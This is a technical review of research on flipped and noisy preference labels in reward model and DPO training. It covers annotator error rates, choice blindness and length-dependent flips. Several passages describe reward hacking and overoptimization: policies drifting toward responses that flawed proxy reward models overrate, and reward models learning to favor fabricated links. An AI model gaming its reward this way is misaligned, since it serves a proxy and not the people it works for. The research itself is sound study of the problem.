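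Flipping 25% of the labels also made the proxies disagree much more from the start, as measured by the variance among their scores. When Coste and colleagues used PPO to maximize the average score, this variance grew to about two and a half times its starting level, as the policy found responses that only some of the proxies overrated. With the disagreement penalty, it grew by only about 20%. The ensembles still helped when 35% of the labels were flipped.

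With 25% of labels flipped, Coste and colleagues had to raise the KL penalty to 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization in PPO with a single reward model, and this noticeably lowered the final gold score. When they used the lowest score from several reward models, or penalized disagreement among them, a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the gold score.

These results show that ensembles can prevent much of the damage, but they don't isolate the effect of the flips well because Coste and colleagues designed the experiment to compare ensembles with single models. At best-of-12,500, the disagreement penalty improved the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with flipped ones. The larger improvement suggests that flips hurt single proxies more than ensembles, but we can't tell from these final scores how much of the harm came from a downturn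 in the gold score and how much from lower scores throughout.

Dai and colleagues tried a lower rate, flipping 15% of the labels used to train a proxy reward model with 1.1 billion parameters, then repeated their PPO experiments. Every method they tested reached lower gold scores than it had with unflipped labels. This shows that the flips made the policies worse, but not that they caused overoptimization, which had already occurred without them.

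### Selection at a 50% flip rate

Wu used best-of-$n$ to test the reward models trained on HH-RLHF. Gemma-3n-E4B, a small open language model from Google, generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64, and a model trained on the original labels served as the gold model.

Selection became less useful as the flip rate rose. With the original labels, it raised the gold score by 0.335. At a 50% flip rate, it raised the gold score by almost nothing, although the proxy's score still rose with $n$. Wu says this creates an "illusion of optimization" and compares it with overoptimization.

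The reward model trained on uninformative labels chose responses that were about as good as random ones. This fits the theory of random errors, with $s$ in the earlier formula so large that the gain vanished. It isn't a case of overoptimization in which the policy gets worse. The rising proxy score adds no evidence, since the highest of 64 scores is above the average for any reward model whose scores vary.

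Wu's choice of gold model also makes the comparison with the original labels less informative. The gold model came from the same set of clean reward models as the clean proxy. If Wu used the same trained model for both, the gold score had to rise with $n$, because the same model selected and scored the responses. Even if the two models were trained with different seeds, they would probably share some errors, so the test could miss overoptimization at a 0% flip rate and may understate the damage at other rates.

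The test also stopped at 64 samples. That is more than AlpacaFarm's best value of about 16, but the KL divergence is only 3.2, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,024, so a downturn could still appear with stronger selection. Wu also didn't train policies with reinforcement learning, which could have pushed them toward responses that the starting model rarely writes.

### Earlier, or only easier to see?

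Overoptimization also occurs with correct labels, so flips could either move the peak of the gold curve to the left or only make an existing downturn steeper and therefore easier to detect. AlpacaFarm's results fit both explanations. Its curve without flips was still rising at the largest $n$ tested, so it is unknown whether or where that curve would have peaked.

Best-of-$n$ reaches only a limited range of KL divergence, which makes this question hard to settle. At large $n$, the KL divergence is about $\log n - 1$, so raising it by 1 takes 2.7 times as many responses. Generating and scoring 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts took Coste and colleagues about 700 hours of computing on A100 processors. They say they used 25% flips in one set of experiments to highlight overoptimization, which was difficult to observe within this range. Flipping labels can make a failure appear that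 might otherwise take far more responses to observe.

PPO can push a policy further than best-of-$n$, and in experiments by Dai and colleagues it produced overoptimization without flips. That fits the idea that flips make the downturn start earlier. But PPO and best-of-$n$ change a policy in different ways, so a peak that is missing with one won't necessarily appear with the other.

With PPO, flipped labels can also slow reward hacking. They shrink the reward margins, which acts like a stronger KL penalty, so the policy may take longer to reach the responses that the proxy overrates. Dubois and colleagues chose a KL penalty of 0.002 for simulated labels, which included flips, and 0.02 for human labels. Smaller margins could be one reason for the difference. A fair comparison between flip rates would put the reward scores on the same scale or compare policies at the same KL divergence, rather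 than after the same number of training steps.

Flips may also promote overoptimization simply by reducing the information in the dataset. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found more overoptimization with less training data, and Coste and colleagues saw the same trend with 25% flips. At that flip rate, the data multiplier makes the 46,000 pairs Coste and colleagues used equivalent to about 11,500 correct ones. If a proxy trained on 11,500 correct pairs overoptimized just as early, the flips would be no more harmful than the equivalent loss of data.

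If overoptimization began earlier with the proxy trained on flipped labels, the wrong labels would be doing more harm than just removing information. Memorization could be the cause, since Coste and colleagues trained their proxies for five passes through the data, long enough to learn some individual mistakes. They varied the amount of data with and without flips, but used those runs to compare ensembles with single reward models, not to compare wrong labels with missing ones.

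## Do real annotators make mistakes at random?

Real annotators make some random mistakes, but many of their wrong or disputed labels follow a pattern. People disagree more when two responses are close in quality, they have different tastes in length and format, and some share habits such as trusting a link that doesn't work. With uniform flips, by contrast, every pair has one right answer and the same chance of getting a wrong label, and errors are independent of one another.

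### From agreement to error rates

Researchers usually judge preference labels by how often two people pick the same response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind HH-RLHF, reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. For instruction following, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% among the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. For summarization, Shen and colleagues quote 76%. The original source, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), gives 77% between labelers and researchers on summaries from one model, and an estimated 73% across the training data. Wu found the lowest agreement, with 50 participants matching the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the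 50% expected from guessing.

An agreement rate of 63% doesn't mean that 37% of the labels are wrong, because the researchers make mistakes too. If two people each err independently with probability $e$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

With an error rate of 15%, they agree on 74.5% of pairs. Solving for the error rate gives

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

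| Who was compared | Agreement | Error rate if both err equally often | Error rate if one side is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF crowdworkers and researchers | 63% | 25% | 37% |
| Instruction-following labelers | 72.6% | 16% | 27% |
| Summarization labelers and researchers, one model's summaries | 77% | 13% | 23% |
| Summarization researchers with each other | 73% | 16% | 27% |
| Wu's participants and HH-RLHF labels | 56.1% | 33% | 44% |

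Wu infers from the 63% figure that HH-RLHF has baseline noise of 10 to 15%. But if the crowdworkers had mislabeled only 10 to 15% of pairs, the researchers would have had to mislabel 31 to 34% to produce that much disagreement. More likely, the researchers were at least as accurate as the crowdworkers, which puts the crowdworkers' error rate between 25 and 37%.

Wu's own 56.1% is harder to interpret. Wu selected short conversations and responses of 50 to 500 characters, so the pairs were not a random sample. Part of HH-RLHF also comes from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. Wu asked which response was better, so some of the disagreement may come from the different question.

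The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. Suppose annotators err on 5% of the pairs in one half of a dataset and 45% in the other half. Their average error rate is 25%, but they agree on 70.5% of pairs, for which the formula gives an error rate of only 18%. Uneven errors make labels look better than they are, and so do errors that both annotators share. Differences in taste make labels look worse. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other, two randomly chosen people will disagree 48% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake.

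### Disagreement without mistakes

Differences in taste are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who thought it was significantly better.

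One such pair answers the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response has 356 words and lists factors to consider, while the second has 53 words and says that it depends on the person. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of diverging pairs and assigned causes to them, sometimes several to one pair:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
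| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect personal preferences rather than annotator error, but the causes are their own interpretation. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so if an annotator clicked the wrong button, the resulting disagreement could easily look like one about length.

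A result from summarization suggests that random error still plays a large part. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, single labels agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels did so 77% of the time. If all the disagreement had come from pairs on which people were evenly split, taking a majority vote would not have raised agreement. If it had all come from independent errors at one fixed rate, agreement should have risen to about 78%. The actual increase is much closer to the second prediction, although taste matters less in judging summaries than in judging open-ended chat.

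Annotators sometimes disagree because they understand the question differently. In *BeaverTails* (2023), 70 crowdworkers judged responses to harmful prompts for a safety dataset, but they and the researchers had different ideas of what made a response harmless. After the researchers revised the criteria, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%, and over two months it climbed from 60–70% to 88–92%. Many of the early "errors" were probably correct by the crowdworkers' own understanding of "harmless". However, *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that maximizing agreement may leave comparisons from which a model can learn only superficial differences.

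Taste cannot explain why one person gives different answers to the same question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 136 of the 683 cases (20%) in which someone rated nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points. An appendix gives 55% for a far larger set of pairs with the same similarity threshold, so the true rate is unclear.

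These ratings don't translate directly into flipped labels, since a person can score a response 50 one day and 100 the next and still prefer it to the alternative both times. Another test by Ghafouri and colleagues comes closer to measuring flips. They chose four pairs of prompts from PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, and a single researcher decided which prompt in each pair was more harmful. Annotators rated the other prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points in 31 of 392 cases, or 8%.

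### Close pairs attract more errors

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, which paired a model's summary with one written by a person, but on only 65% of the hardest, which paired two summaries from the same model. If the disagreement came from independent errors, each researcher was wrong on about 11% of the easy pairs and 23% of the hard ones. When researchers discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95%. Discussion may have corrected mistakes, but may also have led some researchers to defer to others.

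HH-RLHF probably has many hard comparisons, since its paired responses are often similar. Uniform flipping changes the labels of easy comparisons as often as hard ones, so at a rate of 20%, even a pair that every annotator would judge correctly gets a wrong label one time in five.

### Errors that annotators share

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the error that annotator $i$ makes on item $j$ on occasion $t$ into three parts:

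$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\beta_j$ comes from the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ from the annotator's lasting tendencies, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ from passing conditions such as fatigue. Uniform flips simulate only the passing conditions, and with the same effect on every pair. Chew and colleagues found evidence for all three parts in labels for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but they did not test preference labels.

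Differences between annotators do not always violate the assumptions of uniform flips. Suppose some annotators are more careless than others, but all their errors are random. If researchers assign the pairs at random and collect one label for each, the dataset looks the same as one with uniform flips at the average error rate.

For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, each crowdworker wrote prompts and judged the responses to them, usually about four times per conversation, rather than receiving pairs at random. A tired or biased worker's errors would cluster in the topics that worker chose. At one stage, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data, so one person's habits could affect about 4% of it.

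Many workers shared some habits. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, although they were told to reward honesty. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to favor made-up links.

Zhang and colleagues note that annotators as a group tend to favor longer responses, though individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. A wrong label is therefore probably more likely when the worse response is longer, whereas uniform flips are equally likely regardless of length.

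Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters lean in one direction. For each person in PluriHarms, they measured how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half, those with below-median ratios, rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. The researchers then simulated majority votes by five raters. Drawing only from the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but it is not clear how this percentage follows from those counts.

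If inconsistent raters really are more lenient, their errors will not average out. But the ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Prompts about the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a careful rater who separates mild prompts from severe ones will get a higher ratio than someone who rates them all 90. The ratio also varied more between themes than between people. Traits such as age, education and politics hardly predicted it, so developers would struggle to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

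### Choice blindness

Wu's experiment with human annotators tested whether people notice when someone replaces their choice. It adapted a 2005 psychology experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, and they often explained why they had picked that one.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each participant chose the better response in 20 pairs from the HH-RLHF test set. After ten of these choices, Wu showed the participant one response on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a written reason. Six of these pages showed the response the participant had chosen, and the other four showed the one they had rejected. No page showed both responses or indicated whether the one shown was A or B.

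Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86 to 94%). Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. Two AI raters judged the written reasons and counted a swap as detected only if the participant pointed out that this was not the response they had picked. Complaints about the response's quality did not count.

The written reasons were of several kinds:

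| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Gave only general praise or comments | 71 | 35.5% |

The participant who had picked the Venus explanation of Lucifer's name, for example, praised the other response for its "specific and accurate information". But only a minority of the reasons clearly fit the swapped response. Nine participants who hadn't reported a swap during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward, so some may have noticed it without objecting.

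The 91% figure measures how often people miss a substitution, not how often their original labels are wrong. Participants made their choices before the swap, and ordinary annotation doesn't include one. Someone can choose the better response for a good reason, forget the details a moment later, and then accept the swapped response on the next page. The missed swaps suggest that many people hold these preferences weakly, but we can't infer from them how many would choose differently if they saw the same pair again.

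Wu also argues that close pairs are the most vulnerable to choice blindness, but the evidence comes from a parallel test of 15 AI judges. Several more readily accepted a false statement about their choice when their original preference was "weak", which Wu defined as conflicting with the human label. That definition does not measure how close the two responses were.

A more direct test would be to have annotators judge some pairs twice, with enough time between to forget their first answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of the items. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repetition can reveal random slips and unstable preferences, but not consistent errors, because someone who always trusts broken links would give the same answer both times.

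### How much baseline noise is there?

Published estimates of baseline noise often come from software rather than repeated human judgments. Pan and colleagues got their 39% estimate for HH-RLHF from Cleanlab, which typically relies on a model trained on the labels and flags those that conflict with its predictions. They report 47.8% for SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit comments, but 3.6% for HelpSteer.

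The method is circular because the model that checks the labels has learned from them. A weak model flags many correct labels. If annotators share a bias, the model learns it and treats the wrong labels as correct. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. If such a bug is systematic, a model trained on the faulty labels could learn the pattern and flag few of them.

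The format of the labels probably explains much of the gap between Pan and colleagues' estimates. HelpSteer contains ratings of individual responses, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record only which of two responses was preferred. Because Pan and colleagues scored each response on its own, the share of flagged labels in HH-RLHF and SHP could approach 50% even if every comparison was correct.

Agreement and reward model accuracy give a more plausible range for the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF. If errors are random and the researchers were at least as accurate as the crowdworkers, their 63% agreement rate implies that at least 25% of the labels are wrong. The accuracy of Wu's DeBERTa models makes a share above 33% unlikely. This range counts differences in taste as errors, and it misses mistakes that the crowdworkers share with the researchers or that the reward model learned from the crowdworkers'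 labels.

### Why researchers still use uniform flips

Uniform flips are easy to reproduce because another team needs only the dataset, the flip rate and the random seed to create the same labels. To flip close pairs more often, researchers first have to decide how to measure closeness. They usually use a reward model's scores, which also contain errors.

The experimenter also knows exactly what fraction of the labels they flipped. The total error rate depends on how many labels were already wrong, but if those existing errors are random, the combination rule gives the total for any assumed starting rate.

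Uniform flips also make results easier to interpret, because they weaken the evidence in the labels without favoring long responses, confident responses or any other kind. If the experimenter instead targets pairs in which the worse response is longer, a drop in quality could come from lost information or from a learned preference for length.

Some human errors do seem to behave like uniform flips. Besides the gain from majority votes, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that removing workers with poor agreement did not improve its reward models. Labels given with low confidence were less useful, but including them still worked better than leaving them out. We would expect this if the extra errors were mostly scattered and the labels were still right more often than wrong.

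## Does it matter which labels are flipped?

At the same flip rate, flips that depend on a feature the model can detect, such as response length, can do far more harm than random ones. Cho and colleagues found that flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered DPO's pairwise accuracy by one point, while flipping 10% chosen by response length lowered it by almost 12 points. Random errors that occur more often on close pairs seem to be no worse than uniform flips, although one experiment appears to contradict this.

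Flips whose chance depends on the pair are called structured flips. They are closer to human mistakes, which often follow a pattern.

### Random errors on close pairs

Besides uniform flips, Gao and colleagues tried two kinds of noise that fall mainly on close pairs. In stochastic noise, the better response receives the chosen label with probability

$$\sigma(\Delta/\gamma),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two gold scores and $\gamma$ sets the amount of noise. Im and Li used the same kind of noise for what they call uncertain data. In Gaussian noise, a random error shifts each gold score, and the response with the higher total becomes the chosen one. Gao and colleagues use stochastic noise to imitate human inconsistency and Gaussian noise to imitate labels from an imperfect reward model. They tuned both on 1,000 sample pairs until the desired share of labels was wrong.

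For summaries, a noise rate of 20% required a $\gamma$ of 0.9, which gives these chances of a wrong label:

| Gap between gold scores | Uniform flips | Stochastic noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 36% |
| 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 1% |

At equal noise rates, win rates did not differ significantly between the three kinds of noise on either task. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise rate matters, not the type of noise.

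That conclusion is broader than their evidence. Stochastic noise follows a logistic curve and Gaussian noise follows a normal curve, and the two curves nearly coincide when tuned to the same average error rate. The experiment therefore compares only uniform errors with random errors on close pairs. In both cases, every pair is more likely to be labeled correctly than incorrectly as long as the noise rate is below 50%. With a gap of 0.5, for example, about 64 of 100 similar pairs would be labeled correctly, so a model that averages over them still learns the right order.

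Errors on close pairs did as much harm as uniform errors, which is a little surprising because confusing two nearly equal responses should do little harm. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, found that getting close pairs right may not improve a policy's responses much. They trained two versions of DPO on extra labels that show which of two preferences is stronger. The version trained equally on weak and strong preferences ranked 80.0% of test pairs correctly, compared with 71.1% for the version trained more often on strong ones. But its win rate against plain DPO was lower, at 57.8% compared with 62.4%.

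The harm may be similar partly because all pairs change the policy by about the same amount early in training, whichever ones are mislabeled. Any advantage from having the errors on close pairs may have been too small to detect in Gao and colleagues' five to ten runs at each setting.

The type of noise did matter for filtering, which helped against stochastic and Gaussian noise but not against uniform flips. Filtering at a confidence threshold of 0.8 keeps only pairs whose gold scores differ by at least 1.39, regardless of which response the label favors. With 20% stochastic noise on summaries, each remaining pair has at most an 18% chance of being mislabeled, and most have a much lower chance.

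### Flips that depend on length

Cho and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with random flips and with flips that made the labels favor shorter responses. They compared DPO with their own method, GAPO, and with Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed to withstand wrong labels. The table shows pairwise accuracy:

| Flip rate | DPO, random | DPO, length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, length | GAPO, random | GAPO, length |
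|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

Length-dependent flips did more harm than random ones in all 12 comparisons. The size of DPO's drop at a 10% flip rate is less certain. DPO was more accurate at 20% and 30% than at 10%, and the other two methods lost only about four points at 10%. The results also have no error bars, so DPO's 51.7% accuracy at 10% may reflect an unlucky run. Even for the other two methods, length-dependent flips at 10% reduced accuracy about three to five times as much as random ones.

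A short calculation shows why. Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which the chosen response is the longer one. Uniform flips at rate $\varepsilon$ change it to

$$q_{\text{uniform}} = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

Now suppose that an experimenter flips the same number of labels, but only in pairs where the chosen response is longer. Each flip turns a vote for the longer response into a vote for the shorter one, so

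$$q_{\text{length}} = q - \varepsilon.$$

If the longer response wins 55% of the original comparisons, uniform flips at a 10% rate lower its share to 54%. Length-dependent flips at the same rate lower it to 45%, so the labels favor the shorter response. Uniform flips below a 50% rate can weaken the link between length and preference but can't reverse it, whereas length-dependent flips reverse it once the flip rate exceeds $q-\tfrac12$, where $q$ is the longer response's original share of wins. That threshold is 5% in this example.

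The labels still contain information about quality, so a model doesn't have to rely on length alone. But length is easy to detect, and the flipped labels all push the model in the same direction. A model that always preferred the shorter response would be wrong on 55% of the clean test pairs in this example. This could explain why Dr. DPO's accuracy fell below 50%, which random flips at the same rates should not cause.

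Dr. DPO's protection may even have made things worse. Methods of this kind often give less weight to labels that conflict with the model's current ranking. Once a model has learned to prefer short responses, correct labels favoring good long responses conflict with its ranking, so they may be given less weight.

Human annotators tend to favor longer responses, so their errors probably push in the opposite direction. The calculation is the same, but the damage would be harder to see because test labels from the same annotators would share the bias.

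### Flips that depend on several features

*When Human Preferences Flip* used a more complicated rule to choose which labels to flip. A logistic model scored each pair based on the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text was to the policy, and the rewards DPO assigned them. The researchers tuned the model so that the intended share of pairs scored above 0.8, then flipped the labels on those pairs. The rule therefore flipped labels on particular kinds of pairs, such as those with long responses, regardless of which response was better.

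The researchers trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's dataset with a much larger difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The main results don't include uniform flips, so they can't directly show that structured flips do more harm than uniform ones. But the shape of the accuracy curve indicates what the policy learned.

Suppose that a policy learns to rank the flipped kinds of pairs backwards and ranks all other pairs as before. If its original accuracy is $a$ on every kind of pair, and the test set has the same mix of pairs as the training set, its new accuracy is

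$$(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon(1-a).$$

This is a straight line that reaches 50% at a flip rate of 50%. DPO's measured accuracy was close to it:

| Flip rate | HH_Golden, predicted | HH_Golden, measured | UltraFeedback, predicted | UltraFeedback, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 98.9% | – | 68.2% |
| 10% | 89.1% | 93.5% | 64.6% | 61.8% |
| 20% | 79.3% | 83.5% | 60.9% | 58.6% |
| 30% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 57.3% | 55.4% |
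| 40% | 59.8% | 58.6% | 53.6% | 51.9% |

Every measurement is within five points of the prediction, and neither dataset shows the long flat stretch that uniform flips should produce when data is plentiful. The policies more likely learned the rule behind the flips than memorized labels and copied them to similar pairs. Memorization would produce the same line, but these policies saw each pair only once. Part of the drop on UltraFeedback may come from a difference in training data, because the 0% condition used all 61,100 training pairs, while the flipped conditions used the 42,400 with the clearest differences in quality.

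The win rates are harder to interpret because they did not always fall as more labels were flipped. On UltraFeedback, the DPO-trained policy's win rate against its starting policy fell from 67.0% to 56.4% at a 20% flip rate, then rose to 64.7% at 30%. With 1,000 prompts, sampling error is too small to explain this recovery. At a 40% flip rate, the policy ranked pairs little better than chance but still won 64.4% of comparisons. With larger models, raising the flip rate from 20% to 40% lowered the win rate as expected, from 62.9% to 56.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.8% to 35.4% for Mistral-7B.

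Errors that follow a rule are also easier to correct. The paper's method, FA-DPO, estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped and adjusts the loss accordingly. With 40% of the HH_Golden labels flipped, its accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 58.6% for plain DPO and 56.8% for Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss, which uses the same flip rate for every pair.

The test favored FA-DPO because a logistic model produced the flips and FA-DPO estimates them with a logistic model. The researchers made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features. A developer with human labels would first have to guess which features matter.

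FA-DPO also has to learn some of the correct ranking before it can recognize the flips. Labels that favor the worse response in long pairs look the same whether they were flipped or came from people with different preferences about long responses, so the method has to infer from the other pairs that these labels are wrong. It therefore begins with a warm-up stage that fits the flip estimates using what the policy learned early in training. Without the warm-up, accuracy on HH_Golden at a 20% flip rate fell from 97–99% to 77–85%.

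### Reversing the easiest or hardest pairs

Wu's experiment appears to show that errors on close pairs are especially harmful. Wu ranked the HH-RLHF training pairs by reward margin and reversed the labels on either the 30% with the highest margins (the easy swap) or the 30% with the lowest (the hard swap). The hard swap nearly destroyed the signal in both DeBERTa and Gemma, while the easy swap left it largely intact.

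Wu also measured how often the DeBERTa models' choices differed from those of a model trained on the original labels. They differed on 40% of test pairs after the hard swap and 23% after the easy swap. Uniform flips changed 20% of choices at a 30% flip rate. At a 50% flip rate, which makes the labels random, they changed 44%, only slightly more than the hard swap.

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Wu reversed every label in the selected group. Random errors on close pairs partly cancel out because most of the labels are still correct. If every close pair is mislabeled, no correct labels offset the errors, and a model that can recognize such pairs will learn to prefer the slightly worse response.

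This helps explain why the hard swap could do more harm than random errors on close pairs. It can't explain why the easy swap had so little effect, because Wu reversed every selected label there too, and a clear difference between two responses should be easier to learn backwards than a subtle one.

A simple model predicts the opposite of Wu's results. It assumes that the true margins follow a normal distribution centered on zero, that every original label is correct, and that each pair affects the scores in proportion to the size of its margin. The 30% of pairs with the smallest margins then contribute only 7% of the total effect, while the 30% with the largest margins contribute 58%. Flipping the labels of the small-margin pairs leaves 86% of the original effect. Flipping those of the large-margin pairs makes the total slightly negative, so the reward model would begin to rank responses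 backwards.

Wu suggests that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of the learning signal. A pair does affect training less once the reward model scores it correctly and confidently, but a clear pair with a reversed label affects it more.

### Signed and absolute margins

The conflict may arise because "lowest margin" can mean either the lowest signed margin or the lowest absolute margin. The signed margin is the ordinary reward margin, which is negative when the reward model disagrees with the label. The absolute margin is how far apart the two scores are, regardless of sign.

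| Score of chosen response | Score of rejected response | Signed margin | Absolute margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 5 | −4 | 4 |

The last pair has the lowest signed margin, but the model scores its two responses far apart and ranks them in the opposite order to the label.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the training data in a different order, and ranked the training pairs by their average signed margin across the ten models. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average. The team then split the ranked pairs into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group alone.

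Models trained on the two groups with the lowest signed margins did worse than guessing on validation pairs. Models trained on the next two groups were right about half the time, and those trained on the other six were useful. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues reversed the labels in the lowest two groups and retrained, validation performance improved.

The groups with the lowest signed margins contained pairs where the reward models scored the rejected response higher, rather than close pairs. Many of those labels were probably wrong to begin with, so this result doesn't show that reversing close pairs is safe. GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the original labels in the lowest-margin group of 500 validation pairs. The table shows how reversing each group's labels would change that agreement.

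| Group of validation pairs | GPT-4 agrees with original label | GPT-4 would agree with reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| Highest signed margins | 95.6% | 4.4% |
| Margins near zero | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| Lowest signed margins | 16.4% | 83.6% |

It also doesn't show that the annotators had made a consistent kind of mistake. Selecting the labels that conflict with the reward models' ranking gathers scattered errors into one group, without the similar correct labels that would cancel them. A model trained on that group alone will learn to rank responses backwards, even if each error was a random slip. The ten reward models also learned from the same annotators' labels, so they may overlook errors that many annotators share. Reversing disputed labels can also backfire, as Yeh and Li found on PKU-SafeRLHF.

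Wu does not say whether the easy and hard swaps used signed or absolute margins, or which model's scores ranked the pairs. Neither definition explains the results if the scores came from an ordinary reward model trained on HH-RLHF. With signed margins, the hard swap would reverse mostly disputed labels and should have improved the data. With absolute margins, it would reverse labels that were barely more accurate than chance, so it should have done little harm. The easy swap should have been destructive either way, because it would have replaced the most reliable labels with wrong ones.

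Clear pairs may be less useful for training than one would expect from their margins. In the experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, training on the tenth of the data with the highest signed margins did not produce the best reward model, perhaps because the model learned only simple patterns from those pairs. Removing clear pairs could therefore do little harm, but reversing them trains the model on the wrong patterns.

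Wu's results would make more sense if the ranking had been in the opposite direction, or if the margins had come from a very different model, but nothing in the paper shows that either happened. The experiment is weak evidence that errors on close pairs are the most harmful until someone repeats it with a stated definition of the margin.

Even if the hard swap result holds up, it does not describe ordinary annotation. People make more mistakes on close pairs, but their labels would favor the worse response only if they chose it more than half the time. If careful judges are right on 60% of close pairs and tired judges are right on 52%, the tired judges' labels contain less information but still favor the better response on average.

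### Which errors cancel out?

The best predictor of harm is whether the errors share a feature that the model can learn. The next table compares four datasets in which 20% of the labels are wrong. It assumes that the original labels were all correct and that the longer response was better in 55% of pairs.

| Which labels are wrong | What the labels favor | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | The better response in every kind of pair | Errors average out |
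| A random 20%, mostly on close pairs | The better response, but only narrowly in the closest pairs | Errors average out, slowly for the closest pairs |
| All labels in one recognizable fifth of the pairs | The worse response in that fifth | The model becomes surer of the wrong ranking |
| Only labels in pairs where the longer response is better | The shorter response in 65% of all pairs | The model becomes surer that short responses are better |

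Errors that follow a strict rule can have the same effect on the model as random ones. Suppose an annotator mislabels every pair in the last ten minutes of a shift. If the pairs arrive in random order and the dataset doesn't record the time, nothing about the pairs reveals which labels are wrong, and the errors act like uniform flips. If the annotator saves the longest conversations for the end of the shift, the errors correlate with length, and the model can learn them.

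If an annotator prefers the longer response slightly too often, no single label looks suspicious, but a model can easily detect the pattern across thousands of labels. Deliberately chosen flips can do more harm than random flips at the same rate.

The overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Suppose experts relabel 1,000 randomly chosen pairs and disagree with the original label on 100. If the experts chose the longer response in 550 pairs and the original annotators chose it in about 540, the errors are probably unrelated to length. If the original annotators chose it in 650, they preferred the longer response in all 100 disagreements, and a reward model trained on the full dataset will probably learn to overrate long responses.
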